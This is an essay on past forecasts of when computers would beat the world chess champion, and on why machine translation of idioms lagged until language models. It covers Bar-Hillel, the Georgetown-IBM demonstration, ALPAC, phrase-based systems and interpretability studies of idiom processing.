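On the last evening of the twelfth North American computer chess championship, held in Los Angeles in November 1981 (Chess Programming Wiki), the participants discussed when a program might become world champion. Monroe Newborn, who had written McGill University's program Ostrich, thought it could happen within five years. He had already been optimistic in 1977, when he told Sports Illustrated (*Let's Go Big Beige Machine*) that in seven years the best players would come to computer tournaments to learn. Mike Valvo, the tournament director, guessed about ten years, and Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the commercial program Sargon, guessed fifteen. Ken Thompson thought a program that could beat any player was more than twenty years away. A few people said never, but the most common prediction was by 2000 or shortly afterwards.

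Thompson, who had built Belle, one of the strongest machines of the day, was more pessimistic than most people in the room. This may have been because he reportedly thought that brute force might have "hit a brick wall", according to a Usenet post from the same month (mclure, 1981, *John McCarthy and computer chess*). Within nine years he had changed his mind, writing in a preface to a book on computer chess that the defeat of the world champion was "in sight" (Thompson, 1990, *ComputerChess History*).

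Experts were still divided in 1984, when a panel at a computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever defeat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum. That year, Levy predicted that a program would beat a grandmaster in a tournament game by 1994. Deep Thought did so in 1988, six years before his deadline.

Kasparov was wrong by much more. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that in January 1988 a journalist asked him whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He replied, "No way." Ten months later, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen. Kasparov made his forecast about the championship in 1989, when he told a French magazine that no machine would ever beat him, though people sometimes quote his 1988 reply as that forecast. Another former champion, Mikhail Tal, agreed with him. *In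 Chicago*, Nash's report for *Time* from about 1988, quotes Tal as saying that computers lack imagination. Hans Berliner, whose machine Hitech was playing in the same tournament, answered that "ever is far too long a time".

At the 1989 world computer chess championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a Usenet discussion (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), gives the results from a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn. The mean estimate was 2005, leaving out those who said never, and the median looked to be about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building the machine that would become Deep Blue, said 1994, while Levy said 2014.

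The table lists the main forecasts in order. A few were about easier targets than the championship, and for those the last column uses the year a machine reached that target.

| Made in | Forecaster | Method | Predicted year | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | Judgement | 1967 | 30 years early |
| 1963 | Averbakh | Judgement | About 1998, for competing with grandmasters | 10 years late (1988) |
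| 1963 | Horowitz and Rothenberg | Judgement | Centuries away | Centuries late |
| 1968 | McCarthy and Michie | Judgement, with a bet | 1978, for beating Levy | 11 years early (1989) |
| 1973 | Levy | Judgement | "Science fiction" | No date |
| 1981 | Newborn | Judgement | 1986 | 11 years early |
| 1981 | Valvo | Judgement | 1991 | 6 years early |
| 1981 | The Spracklens | Judgement | 1996 | 1 year early |
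| 1981 | Most participants | Judgement | About 2000 | About 3 years late |
| 1981 | Ken Thompson | Judgement | After 2001 | Over 4 years late |
| 1984 | Conference panel | Discussion | No agreement | No date |
| 1986 | Levy | Extended past ratings | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1988 | Kasparov | Judgement | After 1999, for beating a grandmaster | At least 12 years late (1988) |
| 1989 | Kasparov | Judgement | Never | Wrong |
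| 1989 | 43 experts, median | Survey | About 2000 | About 3 years late |
| 1989 | 43 experts, mean | Survey | 2005 | 8 years late |
| 1989 | Hsu | Survey answer | 1994 | 3 years early |
| 1989 | Levy | Survey answer | 2014 | 17 years late |
| 1990 | Hsu's team | Planned speed converted to a rating | Perhaps 1992 | 5 years early |
| 1990 | Berliner's team | Games between programs | Not foreseeable from deeper search alone | No date |
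| 1990 | Ray Kurzweil | Extended computer speed | 1998 | 1 year late |
| 1993 | Robert Hyatt | Judgement | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |
| 1994 | Simon | Judgement | 1997 | None |

### Extending the ratings

Levy (1986) took up the question in *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, published in the journal of the computer chess association. That year he extrapolated from the performance ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and projected that programs would reach world champion level in 1994.

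This was a good forecast, made eleven years ahead and off by only three years. But the method would have worked much less well a decade earlier. We can check this by drawing a straight line from Mac Hack's rating of about 1400 in 1967 to the best program's rating at various later dates, and extending it. The ratings up to 1983 come from Levy's 1984 article, and Deep Thought's comes from Hsu's team. The champion's level is uncertain, so the table uses two targets on the US scale, Fischer's rating of 2780 when he retired and Kasparov's record, which Hsu's team put at about 2900.

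| Line drawn in | Best program's rating | Average gain since 1967 | Reaches 2780 | Reaches 2900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1600 | 29 points a year | 2015 | 2019 |
| 1978 | 1850 | 41 points a year | 2001 | 2004 |
| 1983 | 2203 | 50 points a year | 1995 | 1997 |
| 1990 | 2552 | 50 points a year | 1995 | 1997 |

A careful forecaster in 1974 would have predicted a date around 2015, about 18 years too late. Levy's 1973 remark about science fiction was less foolish than it now looks, because programs had been improving slowly. Progress then sped up as programmers moved to supercomputers and began to build special-purpose machines. From 1983 onwards, the trend consistently pointed to the mid-1990s.

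The predicted date also depends on the year the trend line starts. Starting in 1974 instead of 1967 gives a gain of 67 points a year up to 1983, which predicts a computer champion in 1992 or 1993. Nobody in 1983 could have known that Kasparov would raise the rating a computer needed to 2900. A forecaster using ratings in the mid-1980s could reasonably have named any year from 1992 to 1997, a much narrower range than the experts gave in Edmonton.

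Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extrapolated from computer speed instead of ratings. He estimated how many moves ahead a program must look to play like a champion, and when special-purpose computers would be fast enough to do it. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* reports that he predicted, in a book published in 1990, that a computer would defeat the champion "by the year 1998", which was correct if he meant that year as a deadline.

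### Why some specialists expected a longer wait

Levy's survey answer is odd, because in 1986 his own graph had pointed to 1994. Three years later he gave a date twenty years after that, even though programs had kept up with the trend. He may have come to think that speed would not be enough. The 1990 book with Thompson's preface includes a chapter by Levy on how programs would beat Kasparov, and its editors describe his proposal as a promising form of knowledge engineering that would be quite difficult to carry out. If he believed programmers had to solve that hard problem first, he had a reason to disregard the trend.

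Robert Hyatt, the author of Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 in the survey, but in March 1993, in the discussion started by Phelps and Whitley, he moved his estimate to 2010–2020. He explained that for a couple of years he had puzzled over how a program should value an isolated passed pawn, which has no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way. Such a pawn wins some games outright, but in others the program ties up its pieces defending it. Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program could not search far enough ahead to find out. He had also seen a program keep a rook on the seventh rank, normally a strong post, when there was nothing there to attack and the rook was needed elsewhere.

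Hyatt was right about these weaknesses, but he overestimated how much they would matter. In the same discussion, he estimated that Kasparov was no more than 200 to 300 rating points above the best machines. Programs had been gaining 50 points a year, a rate that would close the gap in four to six years, between 1997 and 1999. Hyatt doubted that Deep Blue would reach 14 plies, and thought that players like Kasparov could survive its tactics even if it did. Although he knew as much as almost anyone about how chess programs go wrong, his forecast four years before the match was worse than his 1989 forecast.

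Other contributors thought a computer would beat the champion in a single game long before it won a match. Don Wedding guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. He was right about the game, which Deep Blue won against Kasparov in 1996, but it won the match only a year later. Roy Eassa expected ten years between the two, and Paul Rubin thought the match would never take place, because no champion would agree to play a machine that kept getting stronger.

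The gap between a machine winning a game against the champion and matching the champion's rating was always likely to be short. A machine rated 200 points below the champion can still win the occasional game, and if it gained 50 points a year, it would reach the champion's rating about four years later.

### Two projections from 1990

Hsu's team and Berliner's team drew opposite conclusions from experiments with chess machines, as the previous section described. Both teams' arguments were also forecasts, but only Hsu's included a date.

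Hsu and colleagues planned a machine that would search a billion positions a second, about 1,300 times as many as Deep Thought. That would let it search about four plies deeper. At 200 rating points a ply, the extra depth would add 800 points to Deep Thought's recent performance of about 2600, for a rating of 3400. They believed that speed alone would make the machine a serious challenger to Kasparov, and that with other planned improvements it would beat him, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov told them privately that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He expected the very best players to prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses, as Levy had done in 1978.

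The 1992 date was a best case. Hsu and his colleagues hoped the new machine would play its first game that year, though Hsu himself had answered 1994 in a survey the year before. The Deep Blue that won in 1997 came five years after 1992, searched only a fifth as many positions as planned, and played far below the projected rating of 3400. But the forecast that a machine of this design would beat Kasparov came true, because the projected rating was 500 points higher than it needed to be.

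The projected gain depended on which experiment a forecaster trusted. The Chess Programming Wiki describes one in which two programmers named Szabo had their program TechMate play 6,882 games against itself. The program gained an average of 156 rating points for each doubling of its search time, about twice the figure that Hsu's team relied on. A thousandfold increase in speed is about ten doublings, so the Szabos' figure would have put the new machine's rating above 4100. Playing a program against itself exaggerates the gain from speed, and this is an extreme case.

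Berliner and his colleagues warned against this sort of projection, writing in a passage Regan quotes that such estimates had "time and again been found to over-estimate the actual gain". They were right about that, since Deep Blue gained less from its speed than Hsu's team had expected. But their main claim, that deeper search would not be enough, applied only to programs that gained no new chess knowledge. Hsu's team added that knowledge, so anyone who expected a long wait because of the warning would have been wrong, even if Berliner's claim was true.

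### Did the forecasts improve?

In the 1960s the optimists were AI researchers and most of the pessimists were chess players, so forecasters as a whole did not start out too hopeful and then lose heart. The record could be read that way, with early optimists predicting too soon, disappointed experts then predicting too late, and a measured trend finally giving the right answer, but the early part of that pattern reflects who was speaking. Levy, who was both an AI researcher and a chess player, moved from disbelief in 1973 to certainty in 1979 and back to a distant date in 1989.

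The experts as a group did about as well as the trend. Their most common guess in 1981 was about 2000, and so was their median guess in 1989. Both were three years late, while Levy's extrapolation was three years early. The trend did much better than many individual experts, whose dates in the 1980s ran from 1986 to never. Anyone who consulted one expert instead of forty could easily have been more than ten years off. The group may also have been lucky, since 2000 is the sort of round number people choose when they mean "in a decade or two".

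These scores depend on a decision by IBM. If the company had dropped chess after losing in 1996, the champion might have held out for several more years. In the later matches that Regan lists, Vladimir Kramnik drew with Deep Fritz in 2002, Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik, who was then world champion, by 4 points to 2 in 2006. According to AI Impacts, 2006 was also the year a program's rating first passed the human record. If we scored the forecasts against 2006, the survey's mean of 2005 would be one year early and Levy's 1994 would be twelve years early. Ken Thompson's guess that it would take more than twenty years for a program to beat every human player would be right.

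After the match, Levy (1997) himself reviewed the predictions, comparing them with two extrapolations, one from positions searched per second and one from yearly gains in rating. He used the results to ask whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov. Although it had won the match, he would say only that it was among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

The surviving forecasts are not a fair sample either. People repeat forecasts that were very wrong, like Kasparov's "never", or nearly right, like Kurzweil's 1998. The Christian Science Monitor cited Kurzweil's chess prediction as part of his "proven track record" in 1999, two years after the match. Levy's line is also easy to pick out in hindsight from the many that someone could have drawn. The Edmonton survey is the best evidence of what informed people expected, because it recorded 43 answers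 before anyone knew which were accurate.

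## Why did idiomatic language resist for longer than chess?

By the mid-1980s, forecasters could plot computer chess ratings by year and extend the trend, but machine translation researchers never had such a trend to work from. They had a successful demonstration in 1954 and a promise based on it. Over the next several decades, computers became vastly faster but still translated idioms word for word.

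### Idioms at the first conference

Researchers knew early on that idioms would be a problem. The first conference on machine translation met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in June 1952, before anyone had programmed a computer to translate. Its programme, *Conference on Mechanical Translation*, lists a paper on idioms for the first full morning. The speaker was Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who held the first full-time post in the field, according to Hutchins's *Looking back to 1952*.

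Bar-Hillel (1952), in *The Treatment of "idioms" by a Translating Machine*, set out to answer critics who said that machines could never cope with idioms. He defined idioms more broadly than most people do, calling a sentence idiomatic for a given machine if the machine's dictionary and rules could not produce a satisfactory translation of it. By this definition no machine could translate an idiom satisfactorily, so its designers had to add to the dictionary or the rules until the sentence was no longer idiomatic for that machine.

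His example was the German *es gibt*, literally "it gives", which means "there is". A programmer could list "there" as a possible meaning of *es* and "is" as a possible meaning of *gibt*, but then *sie gibt eine Puppe* ("she gives a doll") could come out as "she is a doll". It was better to store *es gibt* whole in a separate dictionary of phrases that the machine would search first. The stored translation would still sometimes be wrong, because *es* can refer to a girl (*das Mädchen*) who is giving somebody a kiss. Alternatively, the machine could print "it gives" every time, and an English-speaking editor could learn to change it.

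In the discussion afterwards William Bull, a Spanish scholar, guessed that a list of 1,000 idioms would repair 90 per cent of the translations that word-by-word methods got wrong, and that 10,000 would cover 98 per cent of the idioms in any text. Bar-Hillel agreed that the problem was "only a question of quantity", but he warned about idioms left off the list. An editor would notice if the literal translation of one came out as gibberish, but would miss the error if it made sense and had the wrong meaning.

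### Six rules and 250 words

Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, went to the conference as a sceptic but left wanting to try a practical experiment. He persuaded IBM to lend a computer and a programmer, Peter Sheridan. Paul Garvin, a colleague of Dostert's, worked out the linguistics. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 printed English translations (Hutchins, 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*).

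The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 items, with word stems and endings counted separately. Each item had one or two English equivalents and three codes. The first code determined which rule the program applied to the item, and the program checked the other two when applying the rules of neighbouring words. One rule copied the English equivalent, and another swapped the order of two words. The other four chose between two equivalents by checking the codes of a word before or after, and one of these could also change the word order.

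Reporters particularly liked the sentence "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius". The program produced it like this:

| Russian item | English equivalents | What the program did | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Copied the only equivalent | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal; angle | Found code 222 on the next item, which selects the second equivalent | angle |
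| -a | of | Found no code 23 on the item before, so put "of" in front | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Copied the only equivalent | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation; the relation | Found code 25 in the next word, which selects the second equivalent | the relation |
| -yem | by | Found no code 23 before it, so put "by" in front | by the relation |
| dlyin- and -i | length; of | Treated the ending in the same way | of length |
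| dug- and -i | arc; of | Treated the ending in the same way | of arc |
| k | to; for | Found code 221 on the next item, which selects the first equivalent | to |
| radyius- and -u | radius; to, or nothing | Found code 23 on *k*, so left out a second "to" | radius |

The program could choose "angle" over "coal" without understanding the sentence, because it only had to check whether the ending was *-a* or *-ya*. It had no categories such as noun or verb. The sample sentences included no questions or negatives, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Hutchins concludes that Garvin's rules could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same pattern with a larger dictionary, but that Garvin had made up the codes for the general sentences, including the one with "angle", for the occasion.

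In IBM's 1954 press release *701 Translator*, Dostert said that electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be an accomplished fact in "five, perhaps three years". He thought that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical writing.

This forecast covered only technical prose, though people often cite it as a promise to solve translation in five years. Dostert expected to begin with a separate dictionary for each technical field and to reach everyday language later, once researchers had learned from those dictionaries, so the forecast set no date for idioms. IBM's example of the difficulty of everyday language was "charleyhorse", an American word for a leg cramp that has nothing to do with Charley or horses. The forecast failed even on technical prose. When the Georgetown project won government money in 1956, its researchers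 studied the demonstration's codes for a few months and then abandoned them.

### The box and the pen

Since the early 1950s, Bar-Hillel had thought that accurate translation without human help was out of reach for the foreseeable future. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) made his case with a story for small children, in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

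"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where a child plays. When English speakers read that a toy box is in the pen, they choose the second meaning without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make that choice, because it depends on knowing how big things are. A toy box fits in a playpen but not in a fountain pen, and no dictionary or grammar includes that fact.

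In the 1949 memorandum that launched machine translation research, the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of any word by examining enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they also use their own knowledge. Neighbouring words alone can mislead a program. It might learn that "pen" near "inkstand" means the writing instrument, which is right for "the pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "the inkstand was in the pen".

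His colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the knowledge too. Bar-Hillel thought this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and even that would not be enough. Anyone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People don't store these facts but infer them when needed, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inferences at the right moment.

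He admitted that such sentences might be rare in scientific papers, but if they occurred at all, a human would have to check everything. He also warned against judging progress by how much of the ambiguity a program had removed. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of English renderings. A program might cut these to about eighty, leaving four ambiguous words with three meanings each. Resolving those four would take many times the effort of resolving all the others, and some could not be resolved with any amount of effort.

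Bar-Hillel was right that choosing the correct sense of a word often takes knowledge of the world, and every later approach had to get that knowledge from somewhere. But his forecast depended on the only method he could imagine in 1960, people writing the facts into the machine one at a time. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and said that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts and despite all the progress in hardware. This was correct for about half a century. Oettinger (1963), a translation researcher at Harvard, agreed with the main points of the critique.

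Claude Shannon, whose 1950 paper had shown how a computer might play chess, was less absolute. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes him writing in 1963 that machines could translate well enough for a reader to get the general idea, but that first-rate translation would require "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning". He thought this step formidable and gave no date for it. In 1961 he had suggested that translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job. That is a fair description of the neural networks that eventually handled translation, although in 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from imitating nerve cells for another decade or two.

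### The ALPAC report

The Defense Department, the CIA and other American agencies that funded translation research wanted to know what it was producing. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up an advisory committee, known as ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that "none is in immediate prospect".

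The committee had evidence from a test in which people read Russian physics papers either in a human translation or in raw machine output. Those who read the machine output were 21 per cent slower and 10 per cent less accurate, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing the output narrowed the comprehension gap to 13 per cent. The Air Force's system, with its human editors, also cost more than outside contractors, at $36 per thousand Russian words compared with $33.

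ALPAC also printed four systems' translations of the same Russian passage on space biology. The Russian for "guinea pig" is *morskaya svinka*, literally "little sea pig", which is as idiomatic as the English name. Two of the systems produced "guinea pig", presumably because somebody had stored the phrase. Another produced "sea SVINKI", and the fourth, a descendant of the Georgetown system, produced "the maritime piglets". The Air Force system got the guinea pig right but translated what were evidently cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". Twelve years after the demonstration, the systems still had too few stored phrases and still translated ordinary words in the wrong sense.

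Victor Yngve, who led the research at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would come one day, but that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would gain the basic knowledge it required. He had written in 1964 that the field had met a "semantic barrier", and that machines would translate adequately only when they could understand the text. The committee thought a sudden breakthrough was possible but very unlikely. It also saw no urgent need for one, since the government had more translators available than work for them.

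Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, blames the report for ending substantial American funding for about twenty years and for convincing the public that machine translation had failed. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, thought it might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". The report was only part of the cause, however. Georgetown had received no funding since 1963, and the projects at Harvard, Michigan and Washington had closed before the committee reported. A few others, including one at the University of Texas, continued into the 1970s, as did work in Europe and Japan.

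Lack of money explains only part of the delay with idiomatic language. Simon blamed the late arrival of a computer chess champion on how few people had worked on it. But translation had generous support in its first decade, and its researchers mainly learned how much they did not know about language. ALPAC put the total spending at $20 million, though Hutchins thinks the U.S. government spent closer to $12–13 million on translation research in the country.

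### One idiom in two kinds of system

Until about 1990, most translation systems worked by rules. To translate "The old man kicked the bucket yesterday" into German, such a system reduces "kicked" to "kick" plus a past tense, looks up each word, and parses the sentence to identify "the old man" as the subject and "the bucket" as the object. Further rules turn this structure into a German one and supply the right endings. The result is *Der alte Mann trat gestern gegen den Eimer*, which is correct German but means that he literally kicked a pail. Every rule has worked correctly, but the rules assemble the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words, and an idiom's meaning can't be assembled that way. A German editor would see nothing wrong with the result, which makes it the sort of error Bar-Hillel had feared in 1952.

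The remedy is still his phrase dictionary, with an entry that translates "kick the bucket" as *sterben*, to die. The entry has to cover "kicks", "kicking" and "kicked the proverbial bucket", but not "the bucket was kicked", which is nearly always about a pail. By contrast, "the beans were spilled" can still be about a secret. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Idioms* (Salton, Ross and Kelleher, 2014) contrasts "by and large", which never changes its form, with "hold fire", which also appears as "held fire" and "hold one's fire". A programmer can store "by and large" as if it were one long word, but most other idioms need their own rules for how they can vary.

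The new entry also makes the system misread "The cleaner kicked the bucket and water ran across the floor" as saying that the cleaner died. A programmer might add a rule that keeps the literal meaning whenever "water" is nearby, but the system would then take "The old man kicked the bucket and left the water bill unpaid" literally. As with the box and the pen, people understand both sentences because they know how the world works, including that a kicked pail may spill and that people can die with bills unpaid.

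Around 1990, researchers at IBM began to replace hand-written rules with statistics from large collections of text that people had already translated. By the 2000s, the leading systems translated phrase by phrase, where a "phrase" was any run of words that appeared often enough, even if it wasn't a grammatical unit. These systems cut a sentence into phrases, translated each one, and reordered them if necessary. They scored each candidate translation mainly by how often the training text paired these phrases and how natural the German was, judged a few words at a time.

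The system can learn "kicked the bucket" as a single unit, but only if the phrase appears in its training text. Otherwise it translates "kicked" and "the bucket" separately, and the German says that the old man hit a pail. Suppose instead that the phrase appears five times, four of them about real buckets. The literal translation then starts with a four-to-one advantage in every sentence, whatever the sentence is about. The check for natural German might overturn this, because texts mention old men dying far more often than old men kicking pails. But the same is true of cleaners, so the check would also produce a German sentence in which a cleaner who kicked a real bucket dies. The system can't consider what the whole passage is about.

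Salton and colleagues measured how much idioms reduced the quality of machine translation. They trained a standard phrase-based system to translate English into Brazilian Portuguese, using 17.3 million pairs of sentences, and tested it on 280 sentences that each used one of 28 idioms figuratively, such as "hit the road" and "pull someone's leg". They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human translator's version. The system scored between 23 and 25 on the sentences with idioms, compared with 46 on sentences without them.

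Idioms explain only part of the halving in score. The sentences without idioms came from the same collection as the training text, while those with idioms came from the internet, and any such system does better on text that resembles its training text. Comparing the 28 idioms with each other is fairer, because all their sentences came from the internet. Four of them, including "lose one's head" and "see stars", use the same image in Portuguese, so a word-for-word translation works. Their scores average about 35, while the other 24 average about 22. By this rough measure, the idioms themselves account for a little over half of the original gap.

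The researchers had taken sentences from the internet because their own collection did not contain ten of suitable length for every idiom on the list. Idioms are common as a class, but most individual idioms are rare, so a method that learns from examples learns little about any one of them. Salton and colleagues proposed looking up each idiom in a dictionary and replacing it with its plain meaning before translating, but noted that they would still need a way to tell figurative uses from literal ones. Bar-Hillel had described both the proposed solution and this difficulty 62 years earlier.

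### Watson and the Winograd schemas

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, finishing with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. The show's clues are full of puns and indirect hints, so the win looked comparable to Deep Blue's.

Watson searched a large store of text for possible answers, often hundreds, and ran many separate programs to score how well each fitted the clue. It combined the scores into a confidence estimate and pressed the buzzer only if the estimate was high enough. This worked well because the answer to a *Jeopardy!* clue is nearly always a name or short phrase that appears somewhere in print next to the words of the clue, and Watson did not have to explain or translate puns.

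One of Watson's revealing mistakes was on a clue about the "anatomical oddity" of George Eyser, an American gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Eyser had a wooden leg. Watson found the right body part in the right articles, but its programs lacked the information that having a leg is normal, so it answered "leg".

In the same year, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test that a program could not pass by searching. He named it after Terry Winograd, who had published an early example in the 1970s. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The question is what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

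The two versions of each question differ by only one word so that grammar and word order cannot give the answer away. Both nouns must be plausible with either adjective, as trophies and suitcases can each be big or small, so that a program cannot simply pick the noun that usually goes with the adjective. The question must also be easy for an ordinary adult. Guessing between the two possible answers scores 50 per cent, which makes it easy to see how much better than chance a program is doing.

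The question about the trophy and the suitcase turns Bar-Hillel's problem into an exam question for computers, and it too depends on the relative sizes of objects. At the test's first public contest, in 2016, the best program answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly. Guessing would have scored about 45 per cent, because some questions had more than two possible answers. Language models beat the test within a few years.

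Watson's win and the schemas indicate that in the mid-2010s computers could find facts in text better than the best human players, but still did little better than chance on sentences that required common knowledge to understand. Neither measured idioms directly.

### What chess had and language lacked

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and do not change, so a program can generate every legal move and determine who has won without a human judge. No rulebook lists the acceptable translations of a sentence, and only someone who knows both languages can say whether a new translation is right. Speakers also constantly invent new idioms, so the task keeps growing.

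Language had no equivalent of the Elo rating either. In 1966 ALPAC urged researchers to find an objective measure of translation quality, but BLEU, which became the usual one, appeared only in 2002. A BLEU score of 46 on one set of sentences may not reflect the same quality as a 46 on another, so nobody could plot BLEU scores across decades as Levy had plotted chess ratings.

BLEU is also a poor measure of how well a system translates idioms. If the human translator wrote *starb* ("died") and the machine used the idiom *gab den Löffel ab*, the machine loses points even though its translation is good. A literal translation, in which the old man kicks a pail, loses the meaning, but in a twenty-word sentence it may still match most of the other words and lose only a few points. Average scores could therefore rise for years while systems kept mistranslating idioms.

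The largest difference was that a faster computer made a chess program play better without any change to the program, but didn't make a rule-based translator more accurate. Statistical translation systems did benefit from more computing power, because they could learn from more text, but people had to translate that text first. A chess program, by contrast, can play itself a million times overnight. If an idiom turns up once in ten million sentences, collecting a hundred examples of it requires a billion translated sentences. For much of the period, AI researchers had little extra computing power to use in any case.

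A chess program also needs very little information about the world. Deep Blue beat Kasparov with no information about anything outside the board. A program needs the sizes of toy boxes, pens and playpens, in some form, to translate one sentence from a children's story, and no one can predict which facts the next sentence will require.

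## What changed, and how well do language models handle idioms now?

With every earlier method of translation, people had to either enter each idiom in a phrase dictionary or translate enough sentences that used it. A language model can learn idioms from ordinary text in a single language, which people were already writing in huge quantities for other reasons.

### Learning an idiom by predicting words

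To train a language model, programmers feed it text and have it estimate, at every point, the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of one). They then adjust the network's internal numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

Suppose the text contains the sentence "My uncle kicked the bucket in March, and we flew home for the funeral." If the model gives "funeral" a probability of 1 per cent, the penalty is 4.6. At 20 per cent, it falls to 1.6. The network can reduce its penalties over many such passages by treating "kicked the bucket" as a report of a death. Nobody has to mark the phrase as an idiom, although the training text also includes dictionaries and web pages that explain it.

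Language models now train on so much text that even rare idioms appear many times. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens. At 25 tokens to a sentence, that is about 600 billion sentences, so an idiom used once in ten million sentences would appear about 60,000 times. Much of the text is computer code or in other languages, but even a tenth of it would contain thousands of examples. The same idiom would appear only once or twice in the 17.3 million sentence pairs that Salton and colleagues used in 2014.

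The network also has to distinguish different uses of a phrase. It represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers (2,304 of them in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model). Programs of the early 2010s typically gave "bucket" the same vector in every sentence, whether the phrase was "fill the bucket" or "kick the bucket". Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. In a transformer, the vector for "bucket" starts out the same each time, but every layer changes it depending on the surrounding words.

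Attention makes most of this possible. To update "bucket" in "he would kick the bucket", a unit of the network called an attention head scores the words so far for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight of a word = e^(its score) / (the sum of e^(score) over all the words)

If "kick" scores 2, "would" 1 and "the" 0, and we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then blends information from those words, two thirds of it from "kick", and adds the result to the vector for "bucket". Each layer has many heads that run in parallel, and training determines what each one responds to. A second part of the layer, the feed-forward network, then transforms each vector separately.

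### One sentence, two readings

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Huang et al., 2025) traces what happens inside Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, when it reads "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The next word might be "old" or "sick" if he is dying, or "angry" or "mad" if he is kicking a pail. For each of 245 idioms, the researchers chose 20 words that fitted each reading and added up the probabilities the model gave each set. They then disabled one part of the network at a time, replacing its output for the idiom's words with an average, to see which parts mattered.

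The first four layers retrieved the figurative meaning. When the researchers disabled attention in the second layer, the total probability of the figurative words fell by 0.30 on average and that of the literal words rose by 0.16. Disabling it in later layers made almost no difference. The model also kept the literal meaning: in the middle layers, the vector for "because" mostly represented the figurative meaning, while information about the literal one reached the final prediction directly from the words of the idiom.

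The researchers then added a sentence in front, such as "His breath rattled after every step" or "The vending machine ate his coins". When the added sentence supported the literal reading, the early layers still retrieved the figurative meaning, but more weakly, and attention in the next few layers used the added sentence to favour the literal meaning. When the researchers redirected this attention to the opposite context, the prediction shifted towards the other reading.

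A programmer in the 1980s would have needed a separate rule for every clue like the vending machine. However, the experiment explains only how the model succeeds, because Oh and colleagues kept only the cases in which the context pushed the model toward the correct reading.

### Literal translations and beaten tests, 2018–2022

Neural networks replaced phrase-based translation in the second half of the 2010s. Their translations were much better overall, but they still took idioms literally. In 2018 the Israeli prime minister called that year's Eurovision winner a "real darling", but appeared to have called her a "real cow". Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 1*, blame the mistake on automatic translation of an idiom. Fadaee and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the Tip of the Iceberg*, attributed such errors partly to how rarely idioms appear in the usual training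 data. To build a proper test, they searched a large German–English collection for idioms and selected 1,500 sentences for each translation direction.

Switching to transformers did not solve the problem. Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022), in *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, examined transformer translation systems for seven European languages and found that they typically translated idioms word for word. These systems had learned from translated sentences. *Automatic Evaluation and Analysis of Idioms in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reports that training a system on text in one language before training it on translated sentences strongly improved its translations of idioms, even those with no translation in its training data. This is good evidence that the larger supply of text mattered at least as much as the new design.

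Over the same years, models were catching up with people on tests of understanding. In *It's not Rocket Science*, Chakrabarty, Choi and Shwartz (2021) gave models short stories containing an idiom or a simile and had them choose or write a plausible continuation. Models that relied only on their training text did substantially worse than people.

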